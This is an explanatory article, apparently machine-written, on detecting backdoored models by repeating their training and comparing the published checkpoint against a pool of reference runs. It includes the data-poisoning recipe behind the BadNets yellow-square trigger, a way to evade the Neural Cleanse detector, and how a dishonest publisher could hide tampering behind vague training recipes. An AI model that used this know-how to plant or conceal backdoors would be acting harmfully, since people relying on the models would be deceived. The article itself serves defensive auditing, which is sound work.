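# Detecting Backdoored Models by Repeating Their Training and Comparing Checkpoints

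## The audit problem and the idea of a clean reference run

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only on inputs an attacker has chosen. Whoever trains a model can plant one, and the published file gives no visible sign of it. An auditor can look for a backdoor by honestly repeating the training several times, on machines the auditor controls, and comparing the resulting models with the published one. If the published model differs from the repeated models by more than they differ from one another, the auditor has reason to question how it was trained.

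A typical model to audit is ResNet-50, a neural network of a well-known design that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The software library PyTorch offers a trained copy for download. The documentation gives the architecture, the dataset (ImageNet-1K, a public collection of labelled photographs) and the accuracy (76.13% of test images right on the first guess), and mentions a "simple training recipe". PyTorch also offers a newer file, with the same architecture and dataset, that scores 80.858%. There is no particular reason to suspect either file, but a user who wanted to check one would have the architecture, the dataset and the trained model, with only a partial account of how the model was trained. The difference of nearly five percentage points between the two files gives some idea of how much the missing training details matter.

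### How a backdoor hides from ordinary testing

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Liu and colleagues built a detector for US traffic signs from a dataset of 8,612 images. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the enlarged dataset. They did not change the architecture, so the backdoor was entirely in the network's weights.

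The yellow square is the trigger, meaning the pattern, phrase or kind of input that activates a backdoor. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, was 90.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tested this model on ordinary pictures would have measured an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean model. With handwritten digits, there was no loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify any digit with a bright mark in the corner as the next digit up, and it got 0.48% of unmarked digits wrong, compared with 0.50% for a clean network.

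A backdoored model can score well on a test set because accuracy is averaged over ordinary inputs, none of which carries the trigger. Gu and colleagues define the attacker's goals as two conditions. Accuracy on the buyer's test set must reach the buyer's target, and for every input $x$ with $P(x)=1$, where $P$ is a secret function that picks out triggered inputs, the answer must differ from an honestly trained model's. The conditions apply to different inputs, so meeting one barely interferes with meeting the other. A clumsy attack may still lower accuracy, so a poor score can be a warning, but a good score is no evidence that a model is clean. A larger test set doesn't help either, unless it happens to include the trigger.

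Gu and colleagues also consider a model downloaded from a public repository that names the dataset on which it was supposedly trained. They assume the attacker can do anything during training, including adding examples, changing settings, or setting the network's weights by hand.

### Training in a few terms

The adjustable numbers inside a neural network are its weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats one operation, the gradient step. The program takes a batch (a small group of training examples), measures how wrong the network's answers are on it, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a little:

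$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; B_t)$$

Here $W_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $L$ is the loss (the measure of error) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Practical optimisers refine this rule. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. For a small image classifier that trains for 200 epochs, five epochs might take 2,000 steps and the whole run 80,000.

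The starting weights, the order of the examples and the augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the pictures) all depend on chance. A seed is the number that starts a random generator and so fixes these choices. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or at the end of training; the PyTorch download is a final checkpoint. The training recipe is everything else that determines the procedure, apart from the architecture and data: the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the kind of augmentation and the stopping rule.

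### The audit as a hypothesis test

The suspect model, $W^*$, is the published checkpoint. Honest training is a process $R(D, M, c)$ that takes a dataset $D$ and a recipe $M$ and returns weights. Here $c$ is everything that varies between honest runs of the same recipe, such as seeds, software and hardware. The resulting variation among models is called training noise. The null hypothesis is that $W^*$ is a draw from this process.

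The auditor has no formula for how models produced by honest training vary, so the auditor repeats the training honestly to get a sample of them. Each honest training run is a reference run, and a set of them is a reference pool. The auditor also needs a model distance, a number that expresses how different two models are in their weights or behaviour. The auditor then tests whether the suspect model is farther from the pool than the pool's members are from one another. For example, the auditor could carry out 19 reference runs and compute, for each of the 20 models, its median distance to the other 19. If the suspect was trained honestly, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest median distance.

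*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues) uses a test of this kind for a client who rents training from several cloud providers, some of which may cheat. The null hypothesis is that a given server trained honestly, and the test assumes that honest models differ only through the randomness of training. With half of the servers malicious, the test classified 239 of 240 correctly, and the one error was an honest server flagged as malicious. The conditions favored the method, though, because all the servers started from the same weights and trained for only a few epochs before the comparison, so noise had little time to build up. Someone auditing the ResNet-50 download has neither shared starting weights nor such an early point of comparison.

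Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the suspect model probably did not come from recipe $M$ on dataset $D$, which is a weaker conclusion than that the model has a backdoor. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set its detection threshold using clean models that shared one recipe. That threshold flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

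Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that the model is clean, either. The reference runs may vary so much that they hide a real difference, or the distance measure may not capture the behaviour that matters. And if the poisoned examples are in the published dataset, every reference run will learn them too.

### Why not search for the backdoor directly?

Most backdoor detectors depend on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like. For each class, the well-known detector Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the detector reports a probable trigger there. Jia and colleagues call such methods signature-based and their own anomaly-based.

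An attacker can try to work around this assumption. Jia and colleagues lowered the learning rate on the backdoored examples to a hundredth of the normal rate, and Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes in its survey of attacks that most backdoor defences target image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, study semantic backdoors, which may have no fixed pattern. The trigger is a kind of natural input, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes, so a search for a small patch of pixels is unlikely to find it.

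NIST cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Reference runs help because they show what the declared data and recipe teach a model. If the suspect model responds strongly to racing stripes and no reference model does, that response probably did not come from the declared training. The same reasoning applies whatever form the trigger takes.

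A reference pool requires the whole dataset, a good description of the training recipe and enough computing power to train repeatedly. Neural Cleanse, a pattern detector, needs only the model and a few correctly labelled examples. Berta and colleagues suggest that an auditor use pattern detectors alongside the reference pool.

### Three levels of access

How much the auditor can learn depends heavily on what the publisher provides. With the ResNet-50 download, the auditor has checkpoint-only access, meaning a final checkpoint, a known architecture and dataset, and a partly known recipe. The auditor can check whether any plausible honest recipe produces a similar model. A close match is evidence that the publisher trained the model honestly. A mismatch may come from tampering or from a wrong guess about the recipe, and the auditor often can't tell which from the final weights alone. The auditor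 also can't tell from them when in training something went wrong.

The developers of many prominent models release less than this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts language models by openness and places Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM among those released with weights but only partial information about the data. OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia come with their training data and recipe.

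An auditor who can specify the recipe is in a much better position. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that goes mystery shopping. It orders a model from a company that sells training as a service, supplies the dataset, and fixes or learns every detail of the recipe. To judge whether the company delivered what it ordered, the authority trains its own pool of models on trusted machines, some clean and some with backdoors it planted itself. A wrong guess about the recipe can no longer explain a difference between the company's model and the clean ones, but training noise still can. Berta and colleagues assume that the company cannot cheaply guarantee an exactly repeatable result, and point out that a dishonest company can exploit this leeway. The authority can respond by choosing a recipe that makes cheating easier to detect. Berta and colleagues got their most reliable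 results by requesting adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately perturbed images.

An audit is most informative when checkpoints and logs were saved throughout training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the developer hand over a "training transcript" of data, code and intermediate checkpoints. An auditor can then take a short segment of training between two saved checkpoints and check whether the declared data and settings lead from the first to the second. A failed check shows when in training the problem occurred, which a final checkpoint alone cannot show.

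A transcript itself needs checking, since a developer can forge one. In the crudest forgery, which Choi and colleagues mention, the developer claims that training started from the finished weights. An auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues propose cheaper checks that add as little as 1.3% to the cost of the original run, but they concede that any check cheaper than a full rerun will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. This is a serious limitation for detecting backdoors because, as Donaghy and colleagues stress, a few data points can be enough to plant one.

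### The comparison with reproducible builds

Software distributors have a similar problem. Users can read the source code of an open-source program, but most run a binary that somebody else compiled from it. An attacker who controls the compiling machine can add code that appears nowhere in the source, as happened to the company SolarWinds in an attack discovered in 2020.

The remedy is the reproducible build, which Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* describes as one that any party can recreate bit by bit from the same source code, build environment and instructions. Independent parties then compile the program and compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how the Debian operating system made this practical. Debian records each package's exact source version and the versions of all build tools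 in a small file, which anyone can use to reconstruct the environment. By 2021, more than 95% of its 30,000-odd packages built reproducibly. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail the reproducibility check.

This kind of check can detect even a corrupted compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) rebuilds a suspect compiler from source using a second, trusted compiler, much as an auditor repeats someone else's training on trusted machines.

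For models, a hash mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different file, but would have got a different file even if the cluster had not been compromised. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), changing the GPU type can be enough to alter the learned weights, even with the same seed and data order. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore rule out checks for identical output. One alternative they list is to check whether repeated runs are statistically consistent, and comparing a checkpoint with a reference pool is a check of this kind.

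They are right about ordinary training, but the obstacle is an engineering problem. Donaghy and colleagues have since trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, so that every step is bitwise reproducible, meaning it gives exactly the same bits when repeated, even on different hardware. For a model trained this way, a hash mismatch is again evidence that the training was not carried out as claimed.

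Even with bitwise reproducibility, models differ from ordinary software in another way. A reproducible build lets people trust a binary as much as its source code, which a competent programmer can read. A model's source is its training code and its dataset. An auditor can read the code, but is unlikely to look through more than a million photographs for the few with a yellow square.

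## Recovering the training details that were not published

To repeat a training run, an auditor needs the training recipe. If the publisher has released only part of the recipe, the auditor has to work out the rest from the paper, the code repository and the checkpoint.

### How much the recipe matters

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and changed only the training recipe. PyTorch's older recipe, one of their baselines, trains for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, divides the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs, and reaches 76.1% accuracy. Their own best recipe trains for 600 epochs in batches of 2,048, lowers the learning rate smoothly, adds several kinds of augmentation, and reaches 80.4%. The random seed made far less difference. With their 300-epoch recipe, all 100 seeds they tried gave accuracies between 79.50% and 79.98%.

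Some single settings also affect accuracy more than the seed does. In the 300-epoch recipe, lowering the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002 cut accuracy from 79.85% to 78.24%. Switching instead to cross-entropy, the more common loss function, cut it to 79.18%. Raising the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) from 0.02 to 0.03 lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points, a difference that a change of seed could also produce. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the right answer slightly less than full probability, lowered accuracy by 0.27 points in the 300-epoch recipe but raised it by 0.16 in the 600-epoch recipe. Each of these figures comes from a single seed, so the smallest differences are rough.

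The choice of optimiser can make a much larger difference. In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 100 of ImageNet's classes for 15,000 steps per run. The model reached 59.5% with AdamW, a standard optimiser for such networks, and only basic cropping and flipping. It reached 81.2% with Muon, a newer optimiser, and a full set of augmentations.

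The effect of one training detail can also depend on another. When Southworth and colleagues switched off a group of techniques that blend training images and soften their labels, accuracy on a collection of plant photographs rose from 63.6% to 71.0% with AdamW but fell from 80.4% to 76.2% with Muon. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, helps AdamW and hurts Muon. An auditor therefore has to try complete sets of training details instead of settling each one separately.

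### A checklist

Papers and repositories often omit some of the following.

| Detail | What to find out | How it changes the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Peak, warm-up, shape of the decline, final value | Sets how far the weights move and how well they settle at the end |
| Optimiser | Which one, its constants, any cap on the size of the gradient | Changes which patterns in the weights grow strong |
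| Batch size | Examples per step, and any change during the run | Sets the number of steps per epoch and how noisy each step is |
| Weight decay | Strength, and which weights it applies to | Changes the size of the weights |
| Augmentation | Types, strength, image size, software library | Affects which variations in the input the model learns to ignore |
| Label smoothing and loss | Amount of smoothing, exact loss function | Changes how confident the model is |
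| Weight averaging | Whether the published weights are an average over several steps or checkpoints | Gives weights that no single training step produced |
| Stopping rule | Fixed length or early stopping, and the exact criterion | Changes the length of training, sometimes from run to run |
| Choice among runs | Number of runs, and how the publisher picked one | Makes the model score better than a typical run on the test used to pick it |
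| Restarts and skipped steps | When they happened, and what state the publisher restored | Changes which examples the model learned from, and in what order |
| Dataset | Version, filtering, examples held back | Changes what the model could learn |

A paper can easily describe its stopping rule too briefly. Berta and colleagues, for example, mention early stopping with a maximum of 100 epochs, but a reader has to look for the criterion in their code. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) gives the complete rule: training ends after 500 epochs, or earlier if at least 50 epochs have passed since the last improvement of more than $10^{-8}$. The exact rule matters because honest runs can differ widely in the middle of training. At epoch 100 of Wightman and colleagues' 300-epoch recipe, runs with different seeds differed by as much as 10 percentage points in accuracy, and much of that spread disappeared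 only in the last 50 epochs.

Choosing the best of several runs can make a model without a backdoor look slightly unusual. The best of the 100 seeds scored 0.26 points above the average on the main ImageNet test, but a different seed scored highest on a second test set. If a publisher trained ten models and released the best, the auditor could keep the best of every ten reference runs, but each reference model would then require ten training runs. The auditor could instead use less compute by comparing the models on data that played no part in the selection.

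Even the name of an architecture can be ambiguous. PyTorch's ResNet-50 differs slightly from the original design in where the network downsamples the image. The weights have the same shapes in both versions, so a checkpoint file would load into either one.

### The exact dataset

A dataset's name isn't enough to determine which examples a model was trained on. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, but *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson et al., 2020) lists only 45,000 for its experiments. Someone who repeated that training on the full set would use 11% more images. Maintainers also remove images and correct labels over time, and a dataset of web links shrinks as the links stop working.

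Filtering can have a much larger effect. For Open-1B, the language model with bitwise reproducible training, Donaghy and colleagues used a collection of educational web pages with a quality score for each page. They kept only the pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the collection. If a paper named the collection but not the cut-off, the auditor would have the wrong data.

Drift is a particular problem in a backdoor audit because poisoning is also a small change to the dataset. If the suspect model differs slightly from the reference runs, the publisher may have added a few hundred poisoned images, or may have used a version of the dataset that lacked a few hundred ordinary ones. The auditor can't tell which from the size of the difference. A publisher can remove this ambiguity by releasing a hash of every training file. Without these hashes, the auditor should treat each plausible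 version of the dataset as a separate candidate.

### What full disclosure looks like

Open-1B comes with an answer to nearly every item on the checklist. Donaghy and colleagues used AdamW and give all of its constants. The weight decay is 0.1, with a list of the weights that are exempt. The learning rate rises for 667 steps to 0.00045, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. The batch grows in three phases:

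| Training text processed | Sequences per step |
|---|---|
| First 4 billion tokens | 768 |
| 4 to 360 billion tokens | 1,152 |
| 360 to 400 billion tokens | 2,304 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, and each sequence has 4,096 of them.) They name the four public text collections, each one's share of the mix and the three filters they applied. They also list steps they left out, such as label smoothing, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and further removal of duplicate documents.

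They also report that engineering problems interrupted the run, which they completed in seven parts, restarting each time from a saved checkpoint. They skipped five steps whenever the gradient's norm, or overall size, exceeded 5. This happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so the model missed ten of its 80,957 updates.

With this much detail, an auditor can check whether the recipe is consistent. The three batch phases come to about 1,272, 75,446 and 4,239 steps, which add up to the 80,957 that Donaghy and colleagues report. The skipping rule fits less well. Their statistics include a gradient norm of 7.06 at step 247, but they report no skip there. Perhaps the rule was off during the early steps. An auditor who followed the written description would skip five steps that the real run took, so the auditor needs the code as well as the paper.

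### Clues in the checkpoint

Some of the missing details may still be in the checkpoint files. Training software saves more than the weights so that it can resume an interrupted run. The checkpoints in *Representable but Unlearned*, for example, include the optimiser's state and the number of updates so far, and the last one also includes the states of the random number generators. In PyTorch, the optimiser's saved state also lists its learning rate, weight decay and other settings. Publishers often remove this extra data from the final download but may leave it in intermediate checkpoints.

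A file containing only the model can still include a step counter. Many image networks have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. In PyTorch, these layers by default count the batches they process during training and save the count with the weights. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so a count near 450,000 would fit either 90 epochs in batches of 256 or 180 epochs in batches of 512, but would rule out most other combinations.

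Batch normalization layers store running averages of their inputs from late in training, and these averages depend on the data augmentation used. The auditor can pass the training images through the finished network under each candidate augmentation and see which one best reproduces the stored values. Many transformers have no such layers, so this works mainly for older types of image network.

If the code names an optimiser but gives no settings, the publisher probably used the software's defaults. These defaults differ between frameworks and can change between versions. For the optimiser RMSProp, Eilertsen and colleagues used TensorFlow's default decay constant of 0.9, whereas PyTorch's default is 0.99. Augmentation methods also differ between implementations. Wightman and colleagues used those in the timm library, which often add features missing from the original publications.

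The size of the weights gives a clue to the weight decay. At each step, AdamW changes the weights as follows:

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\,u_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $u_t$ is the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it. The decay shrinks the weights, while the updates tend to make them grow. If the updates are roughly at right angles to the weights, the two effects balance when

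$$\|W\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}\,\|u\|^2$$

The norm of the weights therefore depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the weight decay, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. Reaching this balance takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With Open-1B's settings, that is about 22,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues saw the norms of two groups of weights stop growing between 120 and 180 billion tokens. In a shorter run the norms may never settle, in which case they also depend on the starting weights and the length of training.

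Comparing accuracy can rule out poor candidate settings, but it often can't identify the right one. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), language models trained with AdamW at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.008 had the same final loss on held-out text, 3.336. Raising the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01 changed the loss by only 0.005.

Plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the test images can hint at the image size used in training. Wightman and colleagues found that models trained on images 224 pixels wide did better when tested on larger ones, while a model trained on 160-pixel images did no better above 224.

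The model's confidence can also reveal label smoothing. With smoothing of 0.1, the target for the right class is about 0.9 instead of 1, so the model's probabilities on its own training images tend to cluster near 0.9. But blending images also lowers confidence, so the auditor should check the pattern against short trial runs. The raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, can reveal the loss function. Wightman and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and pushes the raw score of every absent class well below zero. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't do this because it depends only on the differences between scores.

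The choice of optimiser affects the singular values of a model's weight matrices, which the auditor can measure directly. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the amounts of stretch. The stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, is close to 1 if one direction dominates and larger if many directions matter. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained the language model GPT-2 on the same text with two optimisers. The average stable rank was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also found more evenly spread singular values with Muon than with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, in results averaged over ten seeds.

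There is no universal cut-off, though. According to *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW sharply reduces the stable rank of a small language model but not that of a small image model. The auditor therefore has to train a few models with each optimiser to find out how it affects this architecture on this data.

### Predicting the recipe from the weights

Researchers have also trained classifiers to infer a network's training settings from its weights. Eilertsen and colleagues did this using 16,000 small image networks that they had trained with randomly chosen settings. For networks of a single architecture, their classifier, also a neural network, identified with fairly high accuracy the dataset, the optimiser, the type of starting weights and whether the data was augmented, but it did poorly on batch size. Much of the information about the optimiser was in the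 biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

These were easy questions compared with an auditor's. There were only three optimisers, each with default settings, and augmentation was either on or off. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, tried to predict numerical settings as well, using networks of about 5,000 weights. Their results varied with the dataset:

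| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Optimiser, from the raw weights | 72.5% to 79.9% correct |
| Learning rate | $R^2$ of 0.37 to 0.49 |
| L2 regularisation (closely related to weight decay) | $R^2$ of 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Fraction of the training data used | $R^2$ of 0.16 to 0.35 |

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. These figures are modest, and predictions would probably be less accurate in an audit, because all the networks in the table shared one seed. An auditor seldom knows the publisher's seed, and Schürholt and colleagues found in separate experiments that varying the seed made prediction harder.

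It is also unclear whether the approach extends to larger models. Many of the network collections listed in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) contain models with only two to five layers. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025), which offers a more varied collection, concludes that accurate prediction will need more advanced methods. Compute is another obstacle. Wightman and colleagues' shortest ResNet-50 recipe took 15 hours on four GPUs, so training 16,000 such models would take almost a million GPU-hours.

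Methods that recover the training data are also coarse. *WARP* (2026) estimates the share of a language model's training data from each of several domains. Its average error was 0.046 for one model and 0.104 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and picks out public documents that would have a similar effect. On a news-sorting task, training on these documents gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen ones and 88% for the benchmark model. Neither method is precise enough to reveal a few hundred poisoned or missing examples.

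Predicting training details from a model's weights works best when there are few possibilities. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifier always identified the right training set from five options, but did so only 46% of the time from 100. These tools are therefore more useful to an auditor for ranking a few candidate recipes than for discovering an unknown one.

### Fitting the recipe to the suspect

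Repeatedly adjusting the recipe until the reference runs resemble the suspect model can hide a backdoor. Suppose the publisher added poisoned images, and the first reference runs differ noticeably from the suspect. The auditor raises the weight decay and then strengthens the augmentation, and each change narrows the gap. After twenty such changes the suspect looks normal, but only because the auditor has found settings that imitate the effect of the poison without using poisoned images.

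The more recipes an auditor tries, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a false match. If each wrong recipe has a 10% chance of making a tampered model look normal, and the attempts are independent, then 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one false match. Recipes also affect accuracy enough to mask an attack. The yellow-square backdoor lowered the traffic-sign detector's average accuracy by 0.7 points, while a change of learning rate alone lowered ResNet-50's by 1.6 points. The tasks are different, so this is only a rough comparison.

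Careful researchers can make this kind of mistake too. Wightman and colleagues chose how tightly to crop their test images based on early runs with one seed. When they checked with ten seeds, their choice was not statistically better than the standard one. They also showed that the training recipe can determine which of two networks scores higher. With a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, that network scored 79.9% on the main ImageNet test and a transformer called DeiT-S scored 79.6%. With a recipe tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S scored 80.4%.

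A dishonest publisher could exploit this by describing the recipe vaguely, or by supplying a convenient "missing detail" after the first comparison fails. This adds to the leeway that training noise already gives the publisher.

The auditor should therefore settle the list of candidate recipes before comparing any reference run with the suspect model. The best evidence for this list comes from papers, old versions of the code, software defaults and step counters, because poisoning a few images doesn't change them. Accuracy, weight norms and singular values can help rule out implausible candidates, but a backdoor might affect them slightly, so the auditor shouldn't use them to fine-tune the recipe. If the publisher has released other models trained with the same recipe, the auditor can use those for fine-tuning it instead, though someone may have tampered with them too.

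The auditor should then write down the candidates, the reasons for including them, the model distance and the decision rule, and give a dated copy to someone else. Computing time will keep the list short. With Wightman and colleagues' 600-epoch recipe, 19 reference runs for each of five similar candidates would take about 42,000 GPU-hours. But leaving out the true recipe can lead to a false accusation.

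If no candidate matches, the auditor should report that result before trying anything else. The publisher may then produce a training log that shows a different schedule. The auditor can reasonably test this new recipe, provided that the log demonstrably predates the audit and the report identifies the recipe as a late addition. The auditor can also run the whole procedure, including any late additions, on a deliberately poisoned model. If that model passes, the procedure is too flexible for a pass to be evidence that the suspect model is clean.

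## Why the same recipe gives different weights

An auditor who recovers every detail of the recipe and follows it exactly will still almost certainly get different weights. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2022) reports five ResNet-50 training runs on ImageNet with the same recipe, seeds and type of GPU. All five networks were about 76.6% accurate, but any two gave different answers for an average of 14.68% of the test images.

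### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise comes from random choices that a seed should fix: the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation and, in many networks, dropout.

A seed can control the content of the training examples as well as their order. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Their software shuffled the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produced a different set of sequences. Even with a fixed seed, the data order can vary. Training libraries often prepare data in several parallel processes, and *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the order can then depend on which process finishes first.

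The remaining source of noise is arithmetic. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, and the rounding depends on the hardware and software, so setting a seed doesn't control it.

### How rounding depends on grouping

In double precision, a common 64-bit number format, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

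$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form, and each addition rounds to the nearest number the format can represent. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.30000000000000004, and the small excess carries over into the total. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.5, with no excess. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the answer.

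The two totals differ by about $10^{-16}$, but neural networks usually train with fewer bits, so the rounding errors are larger. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first, and then 65,504, gives 0, because FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart and −65,503 rounds back to −65,504.

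### How hardware and speed optimisations change the arithmetic

Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Adding 4,096 numbers one after another takes 4,095 steps. A GPU can instead add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes only 12 rounds. This is much faster, but it groups the numbers differently, which can change how the sum is rounded. The order of summation affects the final bits more than anything else does, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026). GPUs with different numbers of processing units divide up the work differently, and so round differently. Some operations add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish, so the same GPU can give different results from one run to the next.

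Data order affects the rounding too. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten small networks on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which give the same result each time they repeat a calculation. In one experiment, a single batch held all 50,000 training images, so shuffling them made no mathematical difference. The networks still made different predictions, because the chip added the same numbers in a different order.

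Another difference comes from the fused multiply-add, which calculates $a \times b + c$ and rounds once at the end. Without it, a chip rounds the product first and then rounds again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and calculates $1.23 \times 1.23 - 1.51$. The exact product is 1.5129, so rounding once gives 0.0029. Rounding the product first turns it into 1.51, and the answer is 0. Real chips keep far more digits, but Donaghy and colleagues note that compilers choose between the two methods differently on different hardware.

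Hardware also varies in how it treats subnormals, which are numbers very close to zero (below about $10^{-38}$ in 32-bit arithmetic). Donaghy and colleagues found that Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. The results of mathematical functions can vary too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that standard software libraries approximate these functions in various ways and don't always round correctly.

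Mixed precision speeds up training by multiplying numbers in a short format and adding the products in a longer one. The usual 32-bit format rounds by at most about 0.000006% of a number's size, while the 16-bit format BF16 can round by about 0.4%. Rounding this coarse can change a model's results even after training is finished. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which the accuracy of one finished language model, run in BF16, shifted by up to nine percentage points when the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation changed. An auditor comparing the answers of the suspect and reference models should therefore run them on the same hardware with the same settings.

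Software libraries offer several kernels (small GPU programs) for the same operation. Many frameworks time the available kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest. If two kernels are about equally fast, two otherwise identical runs may use different ones. NVIDIA's matrix library selects a kernel based on the size of the matrices, so changing the batch size can alter the summation order. Updating the graphics driver can also change the arithmetic. By contrast, Yang and colleagues explain that loading data further ahead of time to speed up a run normally doesn't affect the result, because the GPU still adds the numbers in the same order.

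The number of GPUs can change the data order as well as the arithmetic. Conventional data loaders divide the examples among the GPUs, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a different number of GPUs therefore produces different batches. The GPUs must also add their gradients together, and the order of that addition can vary too.

Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Different NVIDIA GPUs can also produce different numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that several GPU models produced the same random numbers from one seed only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. One GPU differed from the rest at 40,961 numbers, and another at 69,633. This affected dropout in a language model, which needs long lists of random numbers, but not the initial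 weights or the data order. Reusing the publisher's seed on another GPU may therefore produce an entirely different dropout pattern.

### Repeatable on one machine, reproducible on all

A training run is repeatable if the same machine, with the same software, gives exactly the same weights each time. Most frameworks have a deterministic mode that avoids operations whose results vary from run to run. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger because the weights must also match on different hardware.

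PyTorch guarantees reproducible results in deterministic mode only within one release on one platform. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* found that repeated runs with deterministic settings were identical on the same type of GPU but differed between types.

Training a reference model twice to test the set-up can mislead an auditor. If the two files have the same hash, the auditor's own training is repeatable, but the publisher's machine might still have produced different weights. Bitwise reproducible training, like Open-1B's, requires specially written operations.

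### How tiny differences grow

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much a single rounding error can matter. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every source of noise switched off. Then they picked one weight at random, changed it by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows, and trained again. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The two runs soon separated:

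| Point in training | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 0.18 points |
| After 2 epochs | 2.33 points |
| After 3 epochs | 10.42 points |
| After all 500 epochs | about 0.1 points |

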